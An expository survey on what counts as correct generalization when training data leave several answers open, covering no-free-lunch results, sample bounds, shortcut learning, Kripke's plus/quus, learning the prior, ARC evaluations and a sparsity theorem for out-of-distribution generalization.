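# What counts as the correct generalization when the training data leave several answers open

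## Why the training data leave the answer open

In supervised machine learning, a learner receives example inputs with their correct outputs, called labels, and produces a rule for labelling new inputs. Generalization is the rule's success on those new inputs. When the new inputs come from the same source as the examples, a well-developed theory explains how many examples the learner needs. But when they differ systematically from the examples, many rules may fit every example and still disagree about the new inputs, and the examples alone are not enough to determine which answer is correct. David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century when he asked what grounds anyone has for expecting the Sun to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen so far.

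*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs and does extremely well on photos like the ones it trained on. In every training photo, the top-left pixel happens to be red. The rules "report the animal" and "report the animal, but swap the labels if the top-left pixel is not red" therefore both fit the training photos perfectly, but they give opposite answers on a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow.

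The swapping rule is an exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), an operation that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The animal rule outputs x and the XOR rule outputs x ⊕ y. Aaronson and colleagues chose this case because nobody expects a practical system to learn the XOR rule. But a neural network can represent the XOR rule nearly as easily as the animal rule, so our confidence that it will learn the animal rule must rest on something other than the photos. Aaronson and colleagues regard the puzzle as a version of "grue", a riddle about induction that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946.

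### Definitions

A *hypothesis* is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, so the animal rule and the XOR rule are different hypotheses even though they give the same label to every red-pixel photo. A *consistent hypothesis* gives the right output on every training example. An answer is *underdetermined* when consistent hypotheses disagree on it, as they do on the label of a cat with a yellow pixel.

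A *feature* is one coordinate of the input, such as a pixel, a bit or a column in a table. It is *irrelevant* if the true rule does not depend on it. Most people would call the top-left pixel irrelevant to whether a photo shows a cat, but under the XOR rule the label depends on that pixel as much as on whether there is a cat.

The *training distribution* is how probable each input is during training, and the *test distribution* is how probable each input is during later use. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program that learns from United Nations documents. The two distributions match if users give the program more United Nations documents, but differ if users give it their own requests, with more colloquial phrasing and sentences of other lengths. Translating those requests correctly would be *out-of-distribution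 generalization*. The pixel example is an extreme case, since yellow pixels have probability zero in training.

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to one hypothesis rather than another when both fit the training data. A designer may build the bias in explicitly, for instance by allowing only straight lines, or it may be a side effect of how the training procedure searches. A *prior* expresses such a bias as a probability for each hypothesis before the learner sees the training data. A *default* is an assumption, such as "ignore the top-left pixel", that the learner uses to extrapolate until there is evidence against it. Aaronson and colleagues point out that even with the training distribution, test distribution, sample and set of allowed hypotheses all fixed, out-of-distribution generalization can succeed or fail depending on the learner's defaults.

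### Counting the hypotheses that remain

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) count the hypotheses that fit the training data when the learner has no bias. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the correct labels of m inputs. A consistent hypothesis must match those m labels but can assign any of the k labels to each of the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) consistent hypotheses remain. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves k^(n−m−1) of them, whichever label is chosen. The consistent hypotheses are therefore split equally among the k possible labels for any unseen input.

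With the photos boiled down to two features, the animal and the pixel colour, there are four possible inputs and two labels. Training covers two of the inputs, and 2^(4−2) = 4 hypotheses survive:

| Input | Seen in training | Animal rule | XOR rule | Cat whenever yellow | Dog whenever yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | yes | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | yes | dog | dog | dog | dog |
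| Cat, yellow pixel | no | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | no | dog | cat | cat | dog |

For each yellow-pixel input, two hypotheses answer "cat" and two answer "dog". A learner that chooses the animal rule gets both unseen inputs right if that rule is true, both wrong if the XOR rule is true, and one wrong if either of the other two hypotheses is true. Choosing any other hypothesis gives the same spread of errors. Real photos have thousands of pixels, so there are vastly more possible inputs and hypotheses, but the tie is still exact and extends to every photo outside the training set, including those with a red pixel.

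Ebtekar and colleagues also work a numerical example, in which the pull of one answer is harder to shake off. The inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, meaning that numbers wrap round after 18 as hours do on a clock. The learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. What is f(0)? Nearly everyone guesses f(x) = x and answers 0. But the function

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

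fits too, because the added product vanishes at all three observed inputs. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so this cubic predicts f(0) = 9. In all, 19^16 functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19^15 of them (about 15 quintillion) give each possible value of f(0).

Restricting the learner to a small family of functions can narrow the answers to one, but another family of the same size can give a different one. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and the 19 that fit the data each predict a different value of f(0). The family of straight lines has only 361 members, and the only one that fits is f(x) = x. The family x³ − 4x² + ax + b, with a and b free, also has 361 members, and the only one that fits is the cubic that predicts f(0) = 9. The second family looks contrived, and Ebtekar and colleagues concede that they built it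 with the observations in view, but they point out that size does not distinguish it from the first. Which family serves the learner better depends on whether the true function is f(x) = x or the cubic. A preference for lines is reasonable, but the three observations do not supply it.

Experience with earlier problems where lines worked doesn't, by itself, make a line more likely to solve the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same count one level up. They treat a series of learning problems as a single problem, whose inputs are the problems' numbers in the series and whose labels are the complete functions that solve them. However many solutions the learner has already seen, the consistent continuations split evenly over every possible solution to the next problem. They also give a toy version of evolution, in which an infinite population contains creatures that compute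 every possible function on the 19 numbers, in equal proportions. A creature survives the day only if it returns the number it receives. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly, but on the fourth day, with a new input, the survivors do no better than chance. Selection improves on chance only if the starting population already favoured some functions over others.

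Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert, who proved the best-known ones in the 1990s, took them to show that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This average gives every possible labelling of the inputs the same probability, and critics object to that assumption. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove that under this uniform prior every algorithm has the same expected error on unseen inputs as blind guessing, which is (k − 1)/k for k possible labels. They object that the uniform prior makes the training data no evidence about unseen labels. Under it, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, go further and argue that the uniform distribution amounts to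 an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

That objection seems right. An even split among the consistent hypotheses is no reason to think the animal rule and the XOR rule equally probable. But any procedure that takes in only data must still contain an inductive bias, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald also hold. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner without bias cannot generalize. He considered a learner that can express every possible way of sorting the inputs and that rejects a hypothesis only when an example contradicts it. For any input outside the training set, half of the remaining hypotheses label it yes and half label it no, so the learner can classify only the examples it has already seen.

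### The classic sample bound and its assumption

Once a learner has a bias, in the form of a restricted set of hypotheses, there are substantial theoretical guarantees. The standard result comes from *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989), which measures the richness of a set of hypotheses by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each hypothesis is an interval on a line that labels the points inside it "yes". Intervals can pick out any subset of two points, but with three points no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so d = 2.

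Suppose the true rule belongs to the set, and the learner draws m training examples independently at random, with

m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent hypothesis in the set has an error of at most ε. The bound holds for every distribution of inputs, however the learner chooses among the consistent hypotheses.

For a finite set of hypotheses, the guarantee holds because a bad hypothesis, one with error above ε, is unlikely to fit many random examples. Each training example has more than an ε chance of contradicting it, so the chance that it fits all m examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks exponentially as m grows. Summing this chance over all the bad hypotheses gives a bound on the probability that at least one of them fits every example.

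All of this depends on the meaning of "error", which Blumer and colleagues define as the probability of a wrong answer on an input drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. The XOR rule has zero error under that definition because the training distribution never produces a yellow pixel, so no training example can show that it differs from the animal rule. The set containing only these two rules has VC dimension 1, and for ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives a sample size of about 8,300 photos. After 8,300 photos, or even eight million, both rules are consistent with the data and satisfy the theorem's conclusion. If the animal rule is the true one, the XOR rule will still mislabel every photo with a yellow pixel.

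Testing the network on photos held back from training doesn't help either if those photos also have red pixels. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar and Hoelscher, 2026) makes a similar point about the processes that generate data. Infinitely many processes match within a fixed tolerance on the range of inputs used for training but differ by arbitrary amounts outside it, and no criterion computed on that range alone can reliably tell them apart.

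Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of the bound for a test distribution that differs from the training distribution, provided that any event with a noticeable probability in testing also had some probability in training. The rarer such events were in training, the more examples the learner needs. If one training photo in a thousand had a yellow pixel, a large enough sample would probably include a few, and they would eliminate one of the two rules. If training photos never had yellow pixels, no number of examples would be enough.

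### Seeing the new inputs without their labels

A learner might do better if it could see the test inputs in advance without their labels, a setting called domain adaptation, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that the difficulty remains. In one construction, the training inputs are the odd-numbered points of a fine grid on a line, and the test inputs are the even-numbered points. Two candidate labellings agree on every odd point and disagree on every even one. Any learner's test error rates under the two labellings therefore add up to 1, so it must be wrong at least half the time under one of them. This holds however close together the inputs lie, and even though a single fixed labelling governs both training and test.

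Likewise, a million unlabelled photos with yellow pixels would show the network that the pixel has changed colour, but not whether the labels swap. Arjovsky calls out-of-distribution generalization unsolvable without assumptions about the task. Any guarantee needs an assumption connecting the new inputs to the old ones, such as the one in Aaronson and colleagues' theorem that the true rule depends on only a few features.

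## What "correct" can mean on inputs unlike the training data

We need to know what would make a learner's answers on new inputs correct before we ask what it should assume about those inputs. Researchers use at least four standards of correctness and often don't make clear which one they mean.

Learning theorists measure answers against the *true rule*, the rule that produces the labels. Blumer and colleagues count any departure from it as an error in their theorem, and so do Aaronson and colleagues, who extend the theorem and call the rule the "ground truth". People who build systems usually care more about the *designer's intention*, the answer the designer wanted the system to give. Bayesian statisticians look for the *best-supported prediction*, the most probable answer given the evidence and a stated prior. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do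 what people want, appeal to *informed judgement*, the answer people would give if they had taken in the relevant evidence.

These standards usually agree, but they can disagree about the red-pixel photos. Suppose the labels come from faulty software that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the top-left pixel is not red. The true rule then labels a cat with a yellow pixel "dog", though the designer wanted "cat". If instead the designer meant the pixel to be a flag that reverses the labels, but forgot to include a photo without a red pixel, then the designer wants "dog" as well.

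The learner cannot tell these situations apart. If it starts by giving the animal rule 99% probability and the XOR rule 1%, a million red-pixel photos won't change those probabilities, because both rules predict every label perfectly. So its best-supported answer is "cat" in both situations, and people who had seen only the training photos would say the same.

| Standard | Answer for a cat with a yellow pixel, if the software is faulty | The same, if the pixel is a deliberate flag |
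|---|---|---|
| True rule | dog | dog |
| Designer's intention | cat | dog |
| Best-supported prediction | cat | cat |
| Informed judgement | cat | cat, unless someone mentions the flag |

Ignoring the pixel can therefore be reasonable and still give the wrong label.

We can use the true rule to judge a choice only afterwards, because we need the missing label to check the answer. A learner can compute the best-supported prediction in advance, since it depends only on the training data and the prior. One surprising label does not show that the prediction was unreasonable when the learner made it. Intention and informed judgement can also guide a choice if someone asks about the case. For example, the designer can say how to label a cat with a yellow pixel before the system meets one, but nobody will ask about every pixel in a photo.

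Sometimes no true rule determines the correct answer. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a language model on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the letters occur equally often, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule. The training source never produces that prompt, so it defines no probabilities for what comes next and gives no basis for calling a continuation right or wrong. A model can still follow the first rule, for instance by extending "bbaab" to "bbaaba", an example from *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024). The model that Reizinger and colleagues trained did so on 43.7% of the rule-breaking prompts they tried. Two more models, which received extra training on helpful or harmful examples, predicted ordinary strings equally well but had very different success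 rates on the rule-breaking prompts. Preferring the model that balances the letters more often requires a standard other than the true rule.

### Intended solutions and shortcuts

Research on *shortcut learning* treats the rule the designer intended as the correct one. A shortcut is a rule that does well on held-out data from the training distribution but fails on other data where the intended rule would succeed. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where location no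 longer predicted the object. Most people would go by shape, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

The desired generalization also depends on the task. For photos of birds and cars, a system should usually rely on the object's shape and ignore the background. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out that it may be sensible to put colour or texture ahead of shape for traffic signs or medical images. They use the term *underspecification gap* for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform as desired. In one of their experiments, each picture had four tiles, showing a handwritten digit, a vehicle, a garment and a house number, and in training all four matched the label. Ordinary training produced a network that relied on a few pixels of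 the handwritten digit. Teney and colleagues could force other networks to use other tiles, but choosing among the networks still required information from outside the training set.

Other researchers define shortcuts without mentioning anyone's intention. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field has no agreed formal definition. Some definitions depend on whether the model fails to generalize, others on whether the feature's link with the label is causal. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label, beyond what the core features supply, under the training distribution but not under the deployment distribution.

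That definition fits a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks conveyed the doctors' judgement, which may have rested on information that was not in the photo. But the definition does not fit the stars and moons example, where shape alone determines the label. Location adds no information there, even in training, so by this definition the network took no shortcut.

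D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) discuss the ink marks and draw a similar distinction in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A system that ignored the marks would score worse in training, so the training goal and the designer's goal conflict. In other cases the intended rule would score just as well as its rivals, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data.

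D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary held-out photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photos gave almost no indication of how well it would handle the pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues recommend "stress tests", in which designers write down how the system should behave and check it on inputs chosen for the purpose. These tests let designers check a system against their intentions before deployment, but only for the requirements that somebody has written down.

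### Extending a rule or going by similarity

Even when people agree on which feature matters, learners can differ in how they use the others. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) used a distinction from cognitive psychology: a learner can extrapolate by applying a rule that uses as few features as possible, or by comparing a new item with stored examples (exemplars) across all their features.

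Their illustration uses two invented categories, "dax" and "fep", whose members vary in colour and shape. The test item is always a green circle, and the experimenters vary what the learner sees first:

| Condition | Training items | Rule-based answer | Similarity-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond is a dax, purple circle is a fep | depends on which feature the learner favours | depends on which feature the learner favours |
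| Zero shot | green diamond is a dax, purple diamond is a fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond is a dax, purple circle and purple diamond are feps | dax | undecided |

In partial exposure, the rule-based learner has seen diamonds in both categories, so it ignores shape and classifies by colour. The similarity-based learner compares the green circle with the training items and finds that it shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. The rule "a dax is green and diamond-shaped" also fits all three training items, but it makes the green circle a fep. A rule-based learner will choose colour alone over this rule only if it prefers rules with fewer features.

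Dasgupta and colleagues measured a learner's tendency to generalize by similarity as how much worse it did after partial exposure to a distracting feature than in zero shot, when it had never seen that feature in training. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the distracting feature. It got 84% of the test reviews right in zero shot but only 30.1% after partial exposure. Another network, trained to recognize men in photos of celebrities, correctly classified 75% of the blond men when its training set had no blond women, but only 60% when it included them. Adding the photos of blond women made generalization worse, even though the rule the network learned without them would have fit them too.

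Whether a system should generalize by rule or by similarity depends on the application, and Dasgupta and colleagues offer only a preliminary answer. The system should use a rule if it will meet unfamiliar combinations of familiar features and should treat them like other inputs. Similarity works better when rare cases are real exceptions, because a single rule applied everywhere would override them.

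These were small networks, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. Later theory helps explain why one feature can suppress another. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network learning an XOR when a simpler feature also correlates with the label. The simpler feature competes with the XOR signal during training and eventually suppresses it. When the correlation is as strong as possible, the simpler feature always dominates. The proof does not address which feature the network ought to use.

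### Plus and quus

An appeal to intention assumes that the designer meant one particular rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises the strongest doubt about this. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, 5 is the answer that is faithful to their past use of the word.

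Every sum the person has done fits both functions. Their instructions to themselves, such as "count the two heaps together", do not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke argues that the person's disposition to answer 125 does not help either. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition shows what someone will say, which may not be what they ought to say. Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about which rule a person meant. This challenges our assumption in the red pixel example that the designer knew which rule they meant and only the learner did not.

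In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis accepted that use alone does not fix meaning. But he replied that some properties and functions are more natural than others, and that when several interpretations fit a speaker's use equally well, the most natural one is correct. On this view, the person meant addition because addition is more natural than quus. This reply works only if naturalness is a fact about the functions themselves rather than a habit of ours, and a determined sceptic will not grant that.

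Kripke's own solution stops looking for a fact that determines what someone means. It lets us say that someone means plus as long as their answers agree with ours often enough. This is adequate for most engineering, since practically everyone answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, but it makes the designer's intention depend on what other people would accept.

### Asking what informed people would say

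In *Learning the prior*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) proposes building human judgement into training. He objects that a network fitted to old data extrapolates by a "somewhat strange prior", which depends on technical details such as which solution the optimizer finds most easily. A person who had studied the same data might extrapolate quite differently. If the dataset were small, one could have someone study it and label a random sample of the new inputs, then train a network on those labels. The network would only have to handle inputs like those it trained on, and the person would do the extrapolating from old data to new.

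For datasets that are too large to read, Christiano adds a text Z of background assumptions, a few pages long in the simplest version. The procedure searches for the Z that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is the probability people assign to the text Z, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would assign to label y for input x if they took Z as true. The sum runs over the old data. Networks that imitate people's judgements supply these probabilities, because people could not make all the judgements by hand. People then label a sample of the new inputs while consulting the winning text, and a final network learns from those labels.

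Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, illustrates it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* with photos of dog breeds. Every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow, but some in the new photos stand on grass. One candidate text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is an instruction to answer "husky" if the bottom half of the photo has many white pixels. Both fit the labelled photos equally well, so the sum is the same for both, but people find the first far more plausible. The same comparison would select the animal rule over the XOR rule.

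Barnes also shows that the procedure matches Bayesian updating if people supply the prior and the likelihoods. Informed judgement then becomes the best-supported prediction from a human prior, and it is only as good as that prior. Barnes doubts that words could easily convey to a person what a network has learned about protein folding. Geirhos and colleagues add that designers do not always want human answers, since a medical system may be useful because it improves on those answers.

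Searching over long texts is also hard in practice, and in a later comment Christiano suspected that a text that could compete with a neural network might have to look much like the network's own weights. Commenters pointed out that a model could give a disastrous answer so rarely that training would never expose it, and Christiano agreed that the method ensures good behaviour only on average. Barnes calls the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan, which seems fair.

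### Grid puzzles

The answer key for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, relies on informed judgement. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. Many transformations fit the examples, but the intended one is a simple combination of ideas that Chollet considers basic to human thought, such as objects, number and elementary geometry.

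A model can therefore produce the right grid by a rule the puzzle's author did not intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues in Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute measured how often this happens. They gave three models the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, and asked for a grid and a rule in words for each puzzle. They then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that also fitted the examples, or a rule that did not fit.

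The correct output for one puzzle is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead got the right grid by listing the colour codes that occurred least often and returning the second smallest. About 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or ill-fitting rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for human participants. In the same setting, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right and the humans got 73%, so you could not see this difference from accuracy alone.

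The comparison with humans is rough. Around 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. The humans also saw coloured pictures, while the models received each colour as a digit. Sorting colours by number is a much stranger idea to someone looking at a picture than to someone reading digits, and nobody has tested whether people given the digits would sort that way too. When the models received pictures, they made the opposite kind of error. o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid on only 29.2%.

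Newer models score higher on ARC, but the later studies measure something different, so they do not show whether the 27% has fallen. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 public ARC puzzles. Besides producing the usual grid, the models had to use each rule in five other ways, such as writing it as a program, repairing a faulty example and working backwards from an output. The three models that did best on the usual task got 84–89% of the grids right, but the five models passed all five tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles. On 50 newly written puzzles, the range was 1–8%. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and passing five tests is harder than passing one, so these figures do not show that the models had the wrong rule.

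Beger and colleagues also acknowledge that an example they mark as invalid may be valid under another rule that fits the demonstrations. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has a single grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. An earlier program by Michael Hodel, which generates new examples for ARC puzzles, extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. That extension fits the demonstrations, but a solver would have little reason to think of it. Only about 3% of the models' programs passed when the *PotARCin* team tested them on Hodel's broader versions of the puzzles. Counting the rest as failures would hold the models to rules that informed people would not have inferred either.

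For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, and checked by hand that three examples were enough to identify each rule. They tested only models with public weights, so the results don't show how the strongest systems would perform. The best of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. A single correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a model has the intended rule and can apply it reliably. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activity inside the model even when their rules and layouts differed, but Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses this similarity to find its answers.

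A small network was trained from scratch on the puzzles, with no earlier experience to draw on. It solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and for 58% when given 24. Three examples were enough for the people who checked the puzzles because they already had expectations about what a sensible rule looks like.

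## The default of ignoring irrelevant features

Someone who infers a rule from three pairs of grids assumes that most properties of the grids don't affect the answer. People make the same assumption about photos, so they don't usually consider whether the top-left pixel matters. A learner with this default assumes that the true rule depends on few features until an example shows otherwise. Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem about how far a learner can generalize to unseen inputs under this assumption.

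In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of an earlier talk, Aaronson explains why he wanted such a theorem. Learning theory in the 1980s had explained success on familiar inputs, and he hoped to explain success on unfamiliar ones too, perhaps by appealing to sparsity. He worried that a model can behave well in every test before its release, while no theorem implies much about how it will behave on prompts unlike those in its training.

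### The sparsity theorem

Suppose each input has n features. For a hypothesis h, let Feat(h) be the set of features for which changing the feature can change h's output. A hypothesis is *k-sparse* if Feat(h) has at most k members. If we reduce each photo to the animal x and the pixel colour y, the animal rule has Feat = {x} and is 1-sparse, while the XOR rule has Feat = {x, y} and is 2-sparse. This treats "cat or dog" as a given feature. Neither rule is sparse in terms of raw pixels, and which features to count as basic is a separate question.

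The theorem assumes that the true rule f is k-sparse and that every training label is correct. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules the learner allows on any fixed choice of k features. The learner draws m training examples independently, with

m ≥ C · ((d + k log n)/ε) · log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed k-sparse hypothesis h that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε on the test distribution. This holds for every test distribution that gives the features in

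A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f)

the same joint probabilities as the training distribution did.

The set A contains at most 2k features, and the distribution of the others can change in any way. Training and testing need not share a single possible input. Earlier domain adaptation bounds fail in such cases because they depend on whether any hypothesis in the learner's set can distinguish training inputs from test inputs. If the top-left pixel is always red in training and always yellow in testing, the rule "is this pixel yellow?" distinguishes them perfectly, and those bounds guarantee nothing.

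The proof starts with the training distribution. The k-sparse hypotheses have a finite VC dimension, so the classic sample bound applies, and with high probability each consistent h disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution. Whether h and f disagree on a given input depends only on the features in A, since neither rule uses any others. The test distribution gives each combination of values of those features the same probability as the training distribution does, so the probability of a disagreement is still at most ε.

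The k log n term arises because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter. There are at most n^k ways to choose the k features and assign them places in a rule. Aaronson and colleagues show that merging M sets of hypotheses, each with VC dimension at most d, gives a set with VC dimension at most 4d + 10 ln M. With M = n^k, the bound is 4d + 10k ln n.

For features that take only the values 0 and 1, the number of hypotheses is finite, so the counting argument behind the classic bound gives actual sample sizes. With |H| hypotheses, the probability that any with error above ε survives is below δ once

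m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With n = 10,000 features, k = 2 and ε = δ = 0.01, there are about 50 million pairs of features and 16 possible rules on each pair, so |H| is at most about 800 million. Its logarithm is 20.5 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the formula gives about 2,500 examples. After that many, the learner can trust any consistent 2-sparse rule to 99% accuracy, even if 9,996 of the features later behave in a completely new way, as long as the joint distribution of the other four (or fewer) stays the same. Without the restriction to sparse rules, the formula would require more examples than there are possible inputs.

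| Features (n) | Features the rule may use (k) | Examples needed for ε = δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | about 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 3 | about 2,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | about 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 79,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 | about 73 million |

Irrelevant features add little to the number of training examples a learner needs. With k = 3 relevant features, going from a thousand features in total to a million only doubles k ln n, from 20.7 to 41.4. Relevant features add far more if the learner allows every possible rule on them, because k binary features admit 2^(2^k) rules. A learner that expects the answer to depend on 20 features therefore needs some further assumption about how they combine.

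### Why the learned rule's features matter too

It is not enough for the test distribution to match the training distribution on the features that the true rule uses. Aaronson and colleagues show this with the XOR rule. The true label depends only on the animal, but if every test photo has a yellow pixel, the XOR rule is always wrong, even when cats and dogs are as common as they were in training.

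So the guarantee depends on which consistent hypothesis the learner chooses. If the animal rule is true and the learner has chosen it, A contains only the animal, and the guarantee covers photos with a yellow pixel. If the learner has chosen the XOR rule instead, the theorem still holds, but A also contains the pixel, so the guarantee covers only test distributions in which the pixel stays red. The learner doesn't need to know Feat(f) to choose a rule, but nobody can check whether a particular test distribution meets the condition without knowing it.

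The condition also covers how the features vary together. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in training but independent in testing, and each is 1 half the time in both. A learner that picked h(x) = x₂ when the true rule was f(x) = x₁ would make no errors in training but would be wrong on half the test inputs, even though neither feature's own distribution had changed.

### Preferring the rule with the fewest features

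With k = 2, the allowed hypotheses include the XOR rule, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the animal rule to it. Setting k = 1 would exclude the XOR rule, but someone would have to know that one feature is enough. If k is too low, no allowed rule fits the data, and if it is too high, unwanted rules that fit the data are also allowed. The two small families of functions from Ebtekar and colleagues have the same problem, since a small set of hypotheses helps only if it contains a good approximation to the truth.

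A learner can avoid fixing k by looking for a consistent rule that uses no features, then one that uses a single feature, and so on until it finds one. Of the four hypotheses that fit the two-feature version of the red-pixel photos, only the animal rule is 1-sparse, so this procedure selects it. But the preference for fewer features is an assumption added to the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues present it as a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

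The theorem gives the preference some support. A rule that ignores the pixel keeps working when the pixel changes, unless the true rule uses the pixel, in which case the default fails. If the pixel is a deliberate flag, A contains it whichever hypothesis the learner picks, so the guarantee doesn't cover yellow-pixel photos for any choice of h. The default is a bet that features that never varied don't matter. For photos it's usually a good bet, since a typical photo has thousands of pixels and hardly any are flags.

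Preferring rules that use fewer features can also leave ties. In Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons experiment, shape and location each predicted the label perfectly. If a learner receives shape and location as ready-made features, the shape rule and the location rule are both 1-sparse, so the preference doesn't help it choose between them. The theorem's condition also fails when objects move to new corners, because the joint distribution of shape and location then differs from the one in training.

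One way to find a sparse rule is to try every set of k features out of n. With n = 10,000, this is feasible for k = 2, where there are 50 million pairs to check, but not for k = 10, where there are more than 10^33 sets. The theorem concerns only how many examples are enough, and Aaronson and colleagues list explicit algorithms among their open problems.

### Partial overlap and noisy labels

Exact agreement on the features in A is a lot to ask, so Aaronson and colleagues combine the sparsity theorem with their bound for partly overlapping distributions. That bound uses the *weight ratio*,

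ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P_train(E)/P_test(E), over events E with P_test(E) ≥ ε.

The ratio lies between 0 and 1. If it is at least r, any event with a test probability of ε or more had a training probability of at least rε. A rule that errs on a fraction ε of test inputs therefore errs on at least a fraction rε of training inputs, so the classic argument holds with rε in place of ε. The number of examples needed rises roughly in proportion to 1/r.

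Suppose one in a thousand training photos has a yellow pixel but half the test photos do, while cats and dogs are equally common in both sets. The smallest ratio of training to test frequency is then 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the 2,500 examples in the earlier calculation become about 1.26 million. The learner needs that many to protect against every 2-sparse rival at once. To eliminate only the XOR rule, it needs one photo with a yellow pixel, and a random sample of about 4,600 training photos has a 99% chance of including one.

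The ratio is useful only because it is computed over the features in A. If it were computed over whole photos, it would usually be 0, because some pixel is bound to take a value that never occurred in training. Even over A, it is 0 if a feature takes a new value in a noticeable share of test inputs.

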